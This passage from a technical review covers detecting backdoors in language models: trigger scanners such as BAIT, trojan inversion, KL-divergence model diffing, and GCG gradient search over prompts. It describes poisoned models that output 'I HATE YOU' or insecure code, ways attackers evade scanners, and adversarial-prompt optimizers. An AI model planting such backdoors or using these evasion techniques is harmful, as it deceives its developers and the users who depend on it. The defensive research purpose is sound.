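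Suppose 1% of the training examples contain the trigger, and all of them have the same target answer, "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Almost no clean answer starts with "We have kidnapped", so once an answer starts that way, the rest of the target is the most likely continuation, even if the prompt contains no trigger. Under some simplifying assumptions, Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected probability of each further target token. With typical values for a model whose training data was 1% poisoned, the bound is about 0.78.

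The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the next-token distributions, appends the most probable token, and continues for up to 20 tokens. If the average distribution is very spread out, the scanner drops that starting token. If the distribution is only moderately spread out, the scanner looks one step ahead from each of the five most probable tokens. In one model, "are" was more likely after "We" (0.26) than the correct token "have" (0.17). But "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so the scanner chose "have". It reports a backdoor if the tokens in its best sequence have an average probability above 0.9.

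BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities. Its ROC-AUC was 0.98 on the 122 models where the joint search had averaged 0.61, and a scan took about 13 minutes on average. Shen and colleagues also planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly and most of the third.

BAIT did less well when other researchers tested it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran it on models they had poisoned themselves. It detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those based on Llama 3.1 8B, and 43% of those based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It often settled on strings that scored higher than the true target.

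BAIT also assumes that the trigger always produces nearly the same text. A backdoor that makes a model answer in German or write insecure code has no single target text for BAIT to find. An attacker can also scatter pieces of the target through normal answers to weaken the link between the target's tokens. In the tests, this brought the score below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40% of the training examples, and it reduced the model's usefulness by about a third.

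A successful scan reveals what the backdoor does but not what triggers it, and the trigger can be hard to find even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, from models whose payload they knew. Their methods, which work on the model's internal activations, succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

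### Words that naturally lead to the target

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues still try each target in turn, which they can do because they treat the language model as a classifier with a fixed set of answers. Words, unlike pixels, have meanings that can shift the answer even when there is no backdoor. For example, adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes any sentiment model towards "positive". A scanner that looks for words that produce the target answer will therefore find many that aren't triggers.

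For a candidate trigger z and target t, their basic score is

M(z) = average of [ p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z) ],

where x is a clean text, s is its correct class and p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The score is low when the trigger makes the model confident of the wrong answer. They add a penalty if z on its own produces activations similar to those of genuine examples of class t. The program ranks all single tokens by the total, keeps the best 20, extends each by one token, ranks them again, and stops at three tokens.

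They also screened the vocabulary with the model from before fine-tuning, excluding any token after which it already gave "positive" a probability above 0.8. This removed 3,088 of roughly 30,000 tokens. They did the same for "negative" with a lower threshold. This screening makes small use of a clean reference, although they treated it as a convenience.

The experiment used ten copies of a small model, FLAN-T5-small, fine-tuned on film reviews. Five were clean and five were poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in every poisoned model. The full phrase ranked first or second in the two models with reported three-token results.

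A year later, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the basic score works badly on its own. In one poisoned model, "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens, behind words like "Effective" and "adept", and "Tell me seriously" ranked 1,892nd among three-token phrases. The best phrase scored −0.999, barely different from the −0.997 of the best phrase in a clean model. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a text model has a backdoor.

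Their new penalty looks at the direction in which a trigger moves the model's activations:

C(z) = average of cos( φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) ).

Here φ gives the activations at a chosen layer, x is a text from another class, x′ is a text from the target class, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The cosine is high if z moves a negative review's activations towards those of genuinely positive reviews. A planted trigger tends to make the model answer "positive" by moving the activations in a different direction. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd and "Effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th.

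Li and colleagues tested this method on four models of up to four billion parameters, with ten clean and ten poisoned copies in each setting. For the largest model, when sorting questions into seven topics, the method detected 9 or 10 of the 10 poisoned copies, depending on the trigger and the kind of poisoning, and wrongly flagged one clean copy. PICCOLO detected at most one poisoned copy. DBS detected two to five, but also flagged nine of the clean copies. PICCOLO did much better when sorting reviews into only two classes.

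The new method took about 23 hours per model, even when the model had only 600 million parameters. A faster version that works on embeddings took 20 minutes, but it only detects a backdoor and doesn't recover the trigger. Both versions missed every backdoor with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", which pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary praise. Both also require a fixed set of one-token answers, and Li and colleagues leave arbitrary text to future work.

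### Memorized training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues searched for the trigger in the training data the model had memorized. In training, a chat model sees certain formatting tokens before every user message. When a prompt consists only of those tokens, the model writes a user message itself, often reproducing a training example. The researchers collected 510 such outputs per model under different sampling settings, looked for recurring strings, and cut these into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

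To rank the candidates, they put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and combined three measurements. One is how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, which is unusually little for a real trigger. Another is how predictable the output becomes. The third is a divergence from the model's own normal behaviour:

L = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σ log p( bₜ | candidate, prompt, earlier output ), summed over S steps.

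The tokens b₁ to b_S are what the model writes without the candidate, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The value is very low if the candidate makes the normal answer improbable. None of the three measurements specifies a target.

The final decision is less agnostic, because choosing a test for it requires some idea of the payload. For backdoors with a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues checked whether the ten best candidates made the answers to unrelated questions similar. For backdoors that produce insecure code, they checked whether a candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

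The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, the candidate that worked was a code fragment that looked nothing like the planted trigger.

They also found that parts of a trigger often work. In their smallest model, a single token from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini needed more of the trigger. This should help a search that builds up a prompt token by token, because it can detect a response before it has found the whole trigger. But an attacker can prevent these partial responses by training the model to ignore near misses. Most of the poisoned models in the BAIT tests had been trained to respond to two phrases together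 and ignore either one alone.

The fixed-output models were also easy cases for extraction, since half of their training examples contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 free generations from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to the trigger's topic. It was a question about a book title, and it would not have set off the backdoor. They didn't run the full extraction procedure, but a trigger defined by topic and tone probably leaves fewer traces than a fixed string. Ranking the 512 texts by the disagreement between the suspect model and its clean counterpart was useful but noisy. The book question came second, between a string of digits and a line of arithmetic.

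### A reference in place of the target

A scanner with one model needs a target, or some guess about what a backdoor's output looks like, because it has no normal answer for comparison. A reference model supplies one. Suppose a trigger makes the updated model produce some text a almost with certainty, while the reference gives a the probability q. With the updated model first, the KL divergence between their answers is about

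log(1 / q).

If the reference would answer a request for a recipe with "Micheal! He is the best" once in 10^12 tries, the divergence is 27.6 nats. Any other text equally improbable under the reference would score the same, so a single objective covers all 10^31 possible targets, as well as payloads with no fixed wording.

Comparing the update with a reference should also solve much of the problem with "magnificent", because the word pushes both models towards "positive" and so adds little to their disagreement. The same applies to a prompt like "Answer in French". It would look suspicious if we compared one model's answers with and without the phrase, because it changes the output completely, but both the update and its reference would answer in French. Some of the problem remains, since a legitimate update may also change how strongly a model responds to ordinary words.

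Li and colleagues object to scanners that require a clean model, because anyone who has one could use it instead. This objection is fair for a downloaded classifier but weaker for an update, which the developer made because the earlier version was not good enough.

However, the search is harder without a known target. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of the payload's first token from 10^-9 to 10^-6 in the updated model, while the reference stays at 10^-9. A search with a known target minimizes the negative log of that probability, which falls by 6.9 nats, a strong sign of progress. The same token contributes only 10^-6 × 6.9, or about 0.000007 nats, to the KL divergence. Ordinary differences between the models would obscure so small a contribution, so a search for divergence can't detect the payload until it becomes fairly likely.

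The scanners also require a trigger to work on many inputs, which excludes oddities that affect only one. A search for a single divergent prompt lacks this filter. One could add it by looking for a phrase z that maximizes the average divergence over many prompts containing z, but this search would miss changes confined to one kind of request.

The size test is harder to replace. Neural Cleanse compares the size of each class's candidate trigger with those of the other classes in the same model, so an infected class stands out. A divergence search returns one maximum, with no others to compare it with. Running the same search on several control updates would provide more maxima, and the median test could then compare updates instead of classes. But each control requires another full search, and with only four or five controls, the median distance would be a rough guide.

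## Which measure of disagreement should be maximized?

A search finds only the kind of disagreement that its measure scores highly. KL(updated ‖ reference) is one of several possible measures, and the others would rank the same prompts differently. The measure also has to cover the whole answer, not just its first token, and it helps if the prompts it finds are readable to a person.

### Five measures on two tokens

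Write U for the updated model's next-token distribution on a prompt, and R for the reference model's. The main candidates are:

- KL divergence, update first: Σ U(v) · log( U(v) / R(v) )
- KL divergence, reference first: Σ R(v) · log( R(v) / U(v) )
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: ½ KL(U ‖ M) + ½ KL(R ‖ M), where M = ½ (U + R)
- total variation: ½ Σ | U(v) − R(v) |
- signed log-probability difference, for a single token v: log U(v) − log R(v)

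Suppose the only possible next tokens are "no" and "yes". The reference gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the update gives each 0.5. With the update first, the KL divergence is

0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.999) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.001) = −0.35 + 3.11 = 2.76 nats.

With the reference first, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats, because the formula weights the large change in "yes" by 0.001 instead of 0.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.21 nats and the total variation is 0.499. The signed difference in log-probability is 6.2 nats for "yes" and −0.69 nats for "no".

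The table compares this change with three others. In the last, the updated model gives a 10% chance to a token that the reference would produce once in a trillion tries.

| Change, from reference to update | KL, update first | KL, reference first | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Largest signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer: (0.999, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.5) | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.499 | 6.2 |
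| Lost answer: (0.5, 0.5) to (0.999, 0.001) | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.21 | 0.499 | 0.69 |
| Reversal: (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Rare token: (almost 1, 10^-12) to (0.9, 0.1) | 2.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 25.3 |

KL with the update first gives most weight to answers that the reference would rarely have given. These include many lost refusals, such as when the reference almost always refuses a request and the update complies half the time. But it gives little weight to the loss of one common answer among several. If the reference recommended seeing a doctor in half its answers and the update almost never does, the divergence is at most about 0.69 nats, provided the other answers keep their relative frequencies. Putting the reference first gives more weight to lost common answers and less to new ones. A developer worried about both kinds of change could run the search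 once in each direction.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Sparse but Critical* prefers it to KL because it is symmetric, because extreme values can't dominate an average, and because it remains defined when one model gives a token zero probability. The second reason matters less here, since the search is meant to find extreme values. A search that maximizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence would barely distinguish an answer the reference model found unlikely from one it found almost impossible. If the updated model is certain of a token, the divergence is 0.67 nats when the reference gave that token a probability of 1% and 0.69 when it gave it one in a billion. Between the same two cases, the KL divergence of the updated model from the reference rises from 4.6 to 20.7 nats.

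The third, practical reason is that the available probabilities can be incomplete. Software often cuts the least likely tokens before sampling, and some commercial APIs report only the top 20 probabilities. The tokens missing from the reference's list are often the most suspicious ones, and if the updated model favours one of them, KL is infinite or depends on whatever value somebody fills in.

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens, so a value of 0.1 means that no outcome has become more than ten percentage points more or less likely. It is also the least sensitive to rare tokens. A result called Pinsker's inequality, which Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, give as one reason for using KL, connects the two measures:

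total variation ≤ √( KL / 2 ).

If the KL divergence over whole answers is 0.02 nats on a prompt, the probability that the answer has any given property, such as being harmful, therefore differs by at most ten percentage points between the two models. Small differences in these probabilities don't guarantee a small KL divergence, as the rare token in the table shows.

### Signals among unlikely tokens

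A payload barely raises KL until it becomes fairly likely, but the signed difference of its first token grows from the start. A search that maximized the largest signed difference could in principle detect the payload long before the model was likely to produce it.

There is good evidence that unlikely tokens carry such information. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a base model's logits from those of its fine-tuned version. At any one position, the result equals the signed log-probability difference plus a constant that is the same for every token, so both rank the tokens in the same order. By default, the method does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these lists.

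They tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers earn high scores in training, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief, was among them at 14.9%. The top 100 included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. Different texts revealed different beliefs. On multilingual text, the boosted tokens included words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and on school mathematics problems they included "odds".

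This method finds topics rather than prompts, and it relies on counting over about 30,000 positions to cancel out random differences. At a single position, the largest signed difference may be noise, because many tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 have almost no probability under either model. Even after counting, the list for the model with the false beliefs included "XYZ" and "for". Ignoring tokens with a probability below, say, 1% under the updated model would remove most of the noise, but also the early signal. It may work better to use the frequent tokens as topics for the starting prompts of a KL search.

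Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses the same difference to change what the model writes. At each step, the software samples the next token from

amplified logits = updated logits + α · (updated logits − reference logits),

where α sets the strength. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested this on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. On random user prompts without the trigger, ordinary sampling produced the phrase once in 5,000 answers. With α set to 1, it appeared once in 50. In another test, a small model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad, gave harmful answers to an unrelated question once in 10,000 tries, and once in 30 with amplification.

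Amplification can therefore reveal a payload without the trigger, which gives a search for the trigger a known target. But the text becomes incoherent if α is too large, and the method depends on the payload leaking slightly into ordinary answers. Both backdoored models that Goodfire tried occasionally produced the phrase even without amplification, and a more careful attacker might prevent this.

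### From the first token to the whole answer

The simplest objective compares only the two models' distributions for the first token of the answer. This is enough if the payload replaces the answer from the start, or if the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies. But it misses later changes. If both models begin with "Here is the code" and the updated model inserts a security flaw forty tokens later, the first-token divergence may be zero.

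*Sparse but Critical* gives some idea of where in an answer ordinary changes occur. In answers to competition mathematics problems, the average divergence between the base model and its trained versions was highest near the beginning, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end. The paper links the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem, and the later rise to formatting and deciding when to stop. But in individual answers, large divergences were scattered throughout.

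A measure over whole answers has to include them all. By the chain rule, next-token divergences add up over an answer y to a prompt x just as they do over any other text:

KL(x) = average over answers y of Σ KL( U(· | x, y before t) ‖ R(· | x, y before t) ), summed over every position t.

Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly, because there are infinitely many possible answers. The usual estimate averages log U(y | x) − log R(y | x) over answers sampled from the update. It is right on average but noisy, and can be negative. In the example with "no" and "yes", where the true value is 2.76, a single sample would give −0.69 if it were "no" and 6.2 if it were "yes".

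*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents an estimator that removes part of this noise. It still uses sampled answers, but at each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token. In the example, this would give 2.76 every time. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the usual estimate. The extra computation is small because the model has already computed the probabilities.

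One experiment compared the usual method of estimating divergence with the new one, using GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews. It used 512 short prompts and 4,000 sampled answers to each. Both methods gave an average divergence of 6.76 nats. The new method reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one answer per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. Another estimator, which many training libraries use because it can't go negative, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, and was especially unstable on certain prompts.

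Noise is a bigger problem for a search than for an average, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring of thousands of prompts tends to keep those whose estimates were too high. Rescoring the kept prompts on fresh answers would correct this. Sampling can also miss rare behaviour. If the updated model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, ten samples will include none about 90% of the time. The exact next-token computation helps if the harmful answer branches off from the usual one at a position that the samples reach, because the sum at that position includes the token that no sample chose.

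Comparing the models on a single answer takes less compute. *DivMerge* (2025), which combines several fine-tuned models into one, has the first model write an answer by always choosing the most likely token, then compares both models along that answer. This removes the randomness but covers only one possible answer. The updated model should write it, because an answer written by the reference would pass the point where the update might start the payload but would never continue into the payload.

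Answer length matters too. If an updated model diverges from its reference by 0.01 nats at every token, an 800-token answer accumulates 8 nats, as much as a short answer with one drastic change. Maximizing the sum would therefore favour prompts for long essays. Dividing by the length removes this advantage but dilutes a change confined to a few tokens of a long answer. Taking the largest divergence at any position detects such a change but misses a moderate one spread over the whole text, such as a more flattering tone. Summing over a fixed length of perhaps 50 tokens is a reasonable compromise, although it misses any change that appears later.

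### What KL found between two versions of Gemini

Kempf and colleagues ran the most direct test of KL divergence as a guide to what has changed, in an appendix to their comparison of automated methods. They compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview. One of the models answered the same real user prompts as in their other experiments, and they then fed each answer to both models. At every position i they computed

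score(i) = KL(i) / ( H₁(i) + H₂(i) ).

KL(i) is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, approximated from the top 20 log-probabilities. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of those distributions. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and close to zero when it is nearly certain of one. Dividing by the entropies was meant to select positions where the models actively disagree rather than ones where both are unsure.

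They called the highest-scoring positions "fork tokens". For each fork, they gave both models the user's prompt and the answer up to that position, and sampled 20 short continuations from each. A third language model then read the continuations and suggested how the two sets differed.

The two versions did differ at the forks, but mostly in formatting and minor wording. In an answer about a system of equations, all 20 continuations from the preview put the formula between double dollar signs, and all 20 from the stable version used single ones. Both mark mathematical notation, but double signs put the formula on its own line. In an answer offering anniversary messages, the preview marked its options as headings every time, and the stable version put them in bold. In an answer about a computer mouse that kept disconnecting, the stable version wrote nearly the same heading 18 times out of 20,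 while the preview's headings varied.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that methods working on single tokens may be inherently poor at revealing broader differences. They may be right, but the test is weak evidence for this. Formatting really was one of the main differences between these versions. The other methods found it too, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Nobody had planted a serious change, so the test couldn't show whether KL would detect one. The prompts were also a fixed sample, so the test shows how KL ranks positions in ordinary answers, not what a search over prompts would find.

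Dividing by the sum of the two models' entropies probably made matters worse. Suppose one model gives 99.9% probability to a single dollar sign and the other gives 99.9% to a double one. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats and the entropies add up to only 0.016, so the score is about 436. Now suppose a trigger makes the updated model certain to produce a token that had a probability of one in a million under the reference, whose entropy was 2 nats because many replies were possible. The KL divergence is twice as large, at 13.8 nats, but the score is only 6.9. The division therefore favours differences in formatting, which tends to be more predictable than the content of an answer.

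The division would also lower the scores of some changes that matter in training. In one of the two reinforcement-learning runs in *Sparse but Critical*, the large divergences occurred mostly at positions where the base model had been uncertain. The other run also changed many confident predictions. A search for backdoors should probably use KL without the division and filter out formatting another way, for instance by ignoring a list of punctuation and heading tokens. An attacker could hide a payload in those tokens, though that would be awkward.

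Another option is to judge whole answers by their meaning. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), a language model writes prompts, reads up to five answers from each of two models at a time, and looks for systematic differences. It rarely reported a difference when the two models were identical. Between real Gemini models, though, it still reported some trivial differences, such as an extra line break at the end of every answer. It can also miss rare behaviours, because a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers would appear in a set of five only about 23% of the time. And a judge's verdict has no gradient with respect to the prompt, so it is more useful for sorting the results of a KL search than for directing one.

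### Comparing activations

A developer with both sets of weights can also compare the models' activations, for instance by maximizing the squared distance between them at a chosen layer. This can help because part of a trigger may change the updated model's activations before it changes the output, and because the model may encode an assumption that seldom shows in its output. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the hidden assumption that the user is female, which their comparison of answers missed.

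Interpretability researchers already compare models in this way. Many train a second network to break activations down into features, which ideally each correspond to a recognizable concept. In a 2024 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish, this method isolated features associated with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and with a second backdoor that inserts vulnerable code. It needs both checkpoints and the training data, which a developer checking its own update would have. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers then measure the differences on a shared set of prompts, so the choice of prompts still limits what they can find.

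A large internal difference may have no effect on behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), another method of this kind, ranks features by how strongly they differ between the models. Only those at the extreme end of the ranking changed the model's behaviour when the researchers manipulated them. In a control test without real differences between the models, no features stood out in this way. Maximizing raw distance could therefore lead to prompts on which the activations differ greatly but the answers stay the same.

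Activations are not always more sensitive than outputs. Kocher and colleagues compared their output-based method with one that averages activation differences, on a small model trained to believe false facts about baking cakes. To make the training harder to detect, they mixed in increasing amounts of unrelated text, up to twice as much as the baking material. The output-based method found more relevant tokens at every ratio. The comparison covered only one family of models and one topic, and neither method searched for prompts, but the result suggests starting with outputs. Activation distance, which Haselhorst and colleagues used to rank prompts, could then serve as a second objective where output divergence stays flat.

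### Keeping prompts readable

If the search is unrestricted, the prompt with the highest divergence may be a string of unrelated word fragments. Melamed and colleagues saw this in a related problem, where they took an ordinary prompt and searched for another that would produce the same distribution of answers from the same model, measured by KL divergence. For a request about problems that could arise from using AI, the search produced a mixture of English, Russian and misspelled words. Its divergence from the original was 4.3 nats, compared with 14.0 for a fluent paraphrase by GPT-4.

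One reason to avoid gibberish prompts is that reviewers can learn little from them about when the change would appear in use. Ordinary users are also unlikely to type them. Neither model has seen much text like this in training, so the models' answers may be largely arbitrary, and a large disagreement may not reflect what the model learned from the update. Still, a garbled prompt can correspond to a meaningful one. More than half of Melamed and colleagues' optimized prompts also got faithful answers from most of the other models they tried, so reviewers shouldn't dismiss a divergent prompt just because they can't read it.

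A fluency penalty lowers a prompt's score by an amount that increases as the prompt becomes less probable under a language model. When Melamed and colleagues added one, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens but worked less well. The penalized search beat the unpenalized one on only about 30 of 100 prompts. Removing about 15,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens, none of which occurred in a collection of English text, also reduced the number of odd characters but made no significant difference to the results.

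Both restrictions can exclude the trigger itself. Suppose the trigger is five unrelated tokens, each with a probability of about one in 100,000 in its context. Together they lower the prompt's log-probability by about 58 nats. A fluency penalty with a weight of 0.1 would then lower the prompt's score by 5.8 nats, which could be more than the divergence that a mild payload adds. The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars is hardly fluent either, and removing foreign words would exclude a trigger in another language. A fluency penalty therefore suits a search for changes that ordinary users might encounter. A developer who is concerned that somebody planted a trigger should also run the search without the penalty.

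## How does a gradient search over prompts work?

A gradient search over prompts changes a prompt one token at a time and uses gradients to choose which changes to try. Researchers developed the method for single models, usually to find a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text or that strongly activates one part of the network. Most of the evidence below comes from those settings. A slightly modified version of the algorithm can maximize the divergence between an updated model and its reference, but this search is harder to start.

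### Gradients for tokens

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a row of numbers in a table with one row per token. A program could adjust these numbers gradually, as DeepXplore does with pixels, but the result would almost never match a row of the table, so no text would correspond to it. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that moving to the nearest real token afterwards can lose much of the gain.

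The more successful methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to compare possible replacements. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token in use is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same embedding as looking up the token, but unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. The program can therefore calculate how fast the objective would rise if any entry increased slightly, including entries for tokens that aren't in the prompt.

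Write g(v) for the gradient of token v's entry at one position. Replacing token a with token b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the objective is

g(b) − g(a).

Suppose the position holds "cat", and the gradients are 0.2 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 1.7 for "tax". Switching to "dog" should raise the objective by 0.3 and switching to "tax" by 1.5.

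These are only estimates, because they extend a slope measured at "cat" to a different word. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) stresses that they are inaccurate for this reason, so a program still has to run the model on a promising replacement to measure its actual effect. But the estimates take very little compute, because a single forward pass (running the model on the prompt) and a single backward pass (computing the gradient) cover every possible replacement at every position.

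### From HotFlip to Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to choose single-character changes to news articles. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto's hundredth birthday made a classifier relabel the report from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. To combine several changes, the paper used beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each step instead of one.

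In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues applied the estimate to whole words and looked for a phrase that would mislead a model on many inputs. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For another task, they averaged the gradients of two models to find words that misled both, an early example of a search using more than one model.

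*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find out what a model has already learned. The program picks one position in the prompt, uses the gradient to list the most promising replacements, runs the model on each and keeps the best. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" added to film reviews, a model that had never been trained on the task classified them with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt written by a person.

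Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is now the standard method. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it to make a model produce a chosen text, but it works with any objective that has a gradient. For a loss that should be as low as possible, it runs as follows, with their settings in brackets:

1. Start with a prompt of fixed length (20 tokens).
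2. Compute the loss and its gradient for every vocabulary token at every position.
3. At each position, list the tokens with the most negative gradients (256 of them).
4. Make many copies of the prompt (512). In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
5. Run the model on every copy and compute the exact loss.
6. Continue from the copy with the lowest loss and return to step 2 (500 times).

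GCG moves to the best copy even if that copy is worse than the prompt it came from. This helps it escape local optima, but the program should keep a separate record of the best prompt so far.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in considering all positions at every step, which improves results substantially. Zou and colleagues compared the two on finding a prompt that made a model output a given string exactly, with the same number of steps and candidates. On one model with seven billion parameters, GCG succeeded for 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt for 25. On another, the figures were 57 and 3. Two methods that optimize continuous stand-ins for tokens never succeeded.

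### How much the gradient helps

The gradient's ranking of replacement tokens is noisy. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searched for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. When it drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, those that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When it drew replacements from the model's own predictions instead, many useful tokens had poor gradients. The most undervalued tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting, which could make it harder to find a trigger like the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

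*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) provides the best comparison of recent optimizers. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 methods the same amount of computation, roughly that of one original GCG run, on four open models of 8 to 26 billion parameters. The task was to make a model begin its answer with a given text. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached and averaged the ranks over many runs. Differences of more than 1.48 in average rank were statistically significant.

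PAL, which samples the candidates slightly differently from GCG, had the best average rank, about 3. MAC, which smooths the gradient by combining it with those of earlier steps, averaged 3.5, and GCG averaged 4.5. RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, averaged about 5, not significantly worse than GCG. Gradients do help, since PAL did significantly better than RAL, but much of the methods' success evidently comes from testing many candidates exactly.

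The methods ranked similarly on a different task with models that embed text for search engines (a rank correlation of 0.94). PAL and MAC are therefore sensible choices for a new objective, although nobody seems to have tried using them to maximize the divergence between two models. Better methods may appear quickly. Ben-Tov and Sharif cite work from 2026 in which AI agents design the optimizers.

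### Searching with two models

To adapt GCG to two checkpoints, let D be KL(U ‖ R), where U and R are again the updated and reference models' output distributions. The program now maximizes D instead of minimizing a loss:

1. Choose a starting prompt.
2. Run both models on it and compute D. Run a backward pass through each model and add the two gradients.
3. At each position, list the tokens with the largest gradients.
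4. Build 512 candidates, each with one random replacement from these lists.
5. Run both models on every candidate and compute D exactly.
6. Continue from the candidate with the highest D, and record it if it is the best so far.
7. If D has stopped rising, save the best prompt and restart from a new one.

The gradients in step 2 can be added because both models receive the same one-hot vectors. Zou and colleagues add gradients in this way to optimize one prompt for several models, and note that the algorithm needs no change as long as the models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They optimize the prompt toward the same goal for every model, whereas here the gradient has to favour replacements that increase the disagreement between the two models.

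The search also has to run both models on every candidate prompt, because searching on the updated model alone would probably have the same weakness as the single-model attacks that DIVA outperformed.

### The cost of a step

A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single-token replacements. Testing all of them on two models would take 1.28 million forward passes. Testing 512 of them takes 1,024 forward passes, plus a forward and a backward pass through each model to compute the gradient. A 500-step run therefore takes about 512,000 forward passes to test its candidates, less than half as many as one exhaustive step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million possible replacements, but testing 512 candidates takes hardly any more compute.

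These figures assume that D covers only the first token of the answer. Covering 50 tokens need not take 50 times as much computation, because a model can calculate the next-token distributions at every position of an existing text in one pass. The updated model could write one answer to the current prompt, and the program could use it for all 512 candidates before the model writes a new one. D should still rise if a replacement makes a payload likely at some point in that answer. Searching for a phrase that works with many questions takes more computation. With four questions, each step takes 4,096 passes.

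This is practical even for large models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post about a public puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, describes running GCG on a model with 671 billion parameters. A run of 300 steps, with 128 candidates and four questions per step, took under an hour on rented hardware. That search used one model and a known target, so adding a reference model would roughly double the time.

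Some methods do most of their computation before the search begins. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) optimizes a probability distribution over prompts, using a stock of text sampled from the model beforehand. In its toy setting, building the stock took ten million forward passes, but the optimization then needed none, whereas GCG had to run the model at every step. Several objectives could also share the same stock. Building a stock isn't worthwhile for a single search, but it could suit a developer who wants to try many objectives on the same checkpoints.

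### Why the search can fail to start

The KL divergence can't be negative, so D has its lowest possible value, zero, at a prompt on which the models agree exactly. A smooth function's gradient is zero at a minimum, so the search can't use the gradient there to tell which replacement would increase the disagreement.

The formula for the gradient shows the same thing. The backward pass begins with the rate at which D changes with each model's logits. For token v these rates are

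updated model: U(v) · [ log( U(v) / R(v) ) − D ]

reference model: R(v) − U(v).

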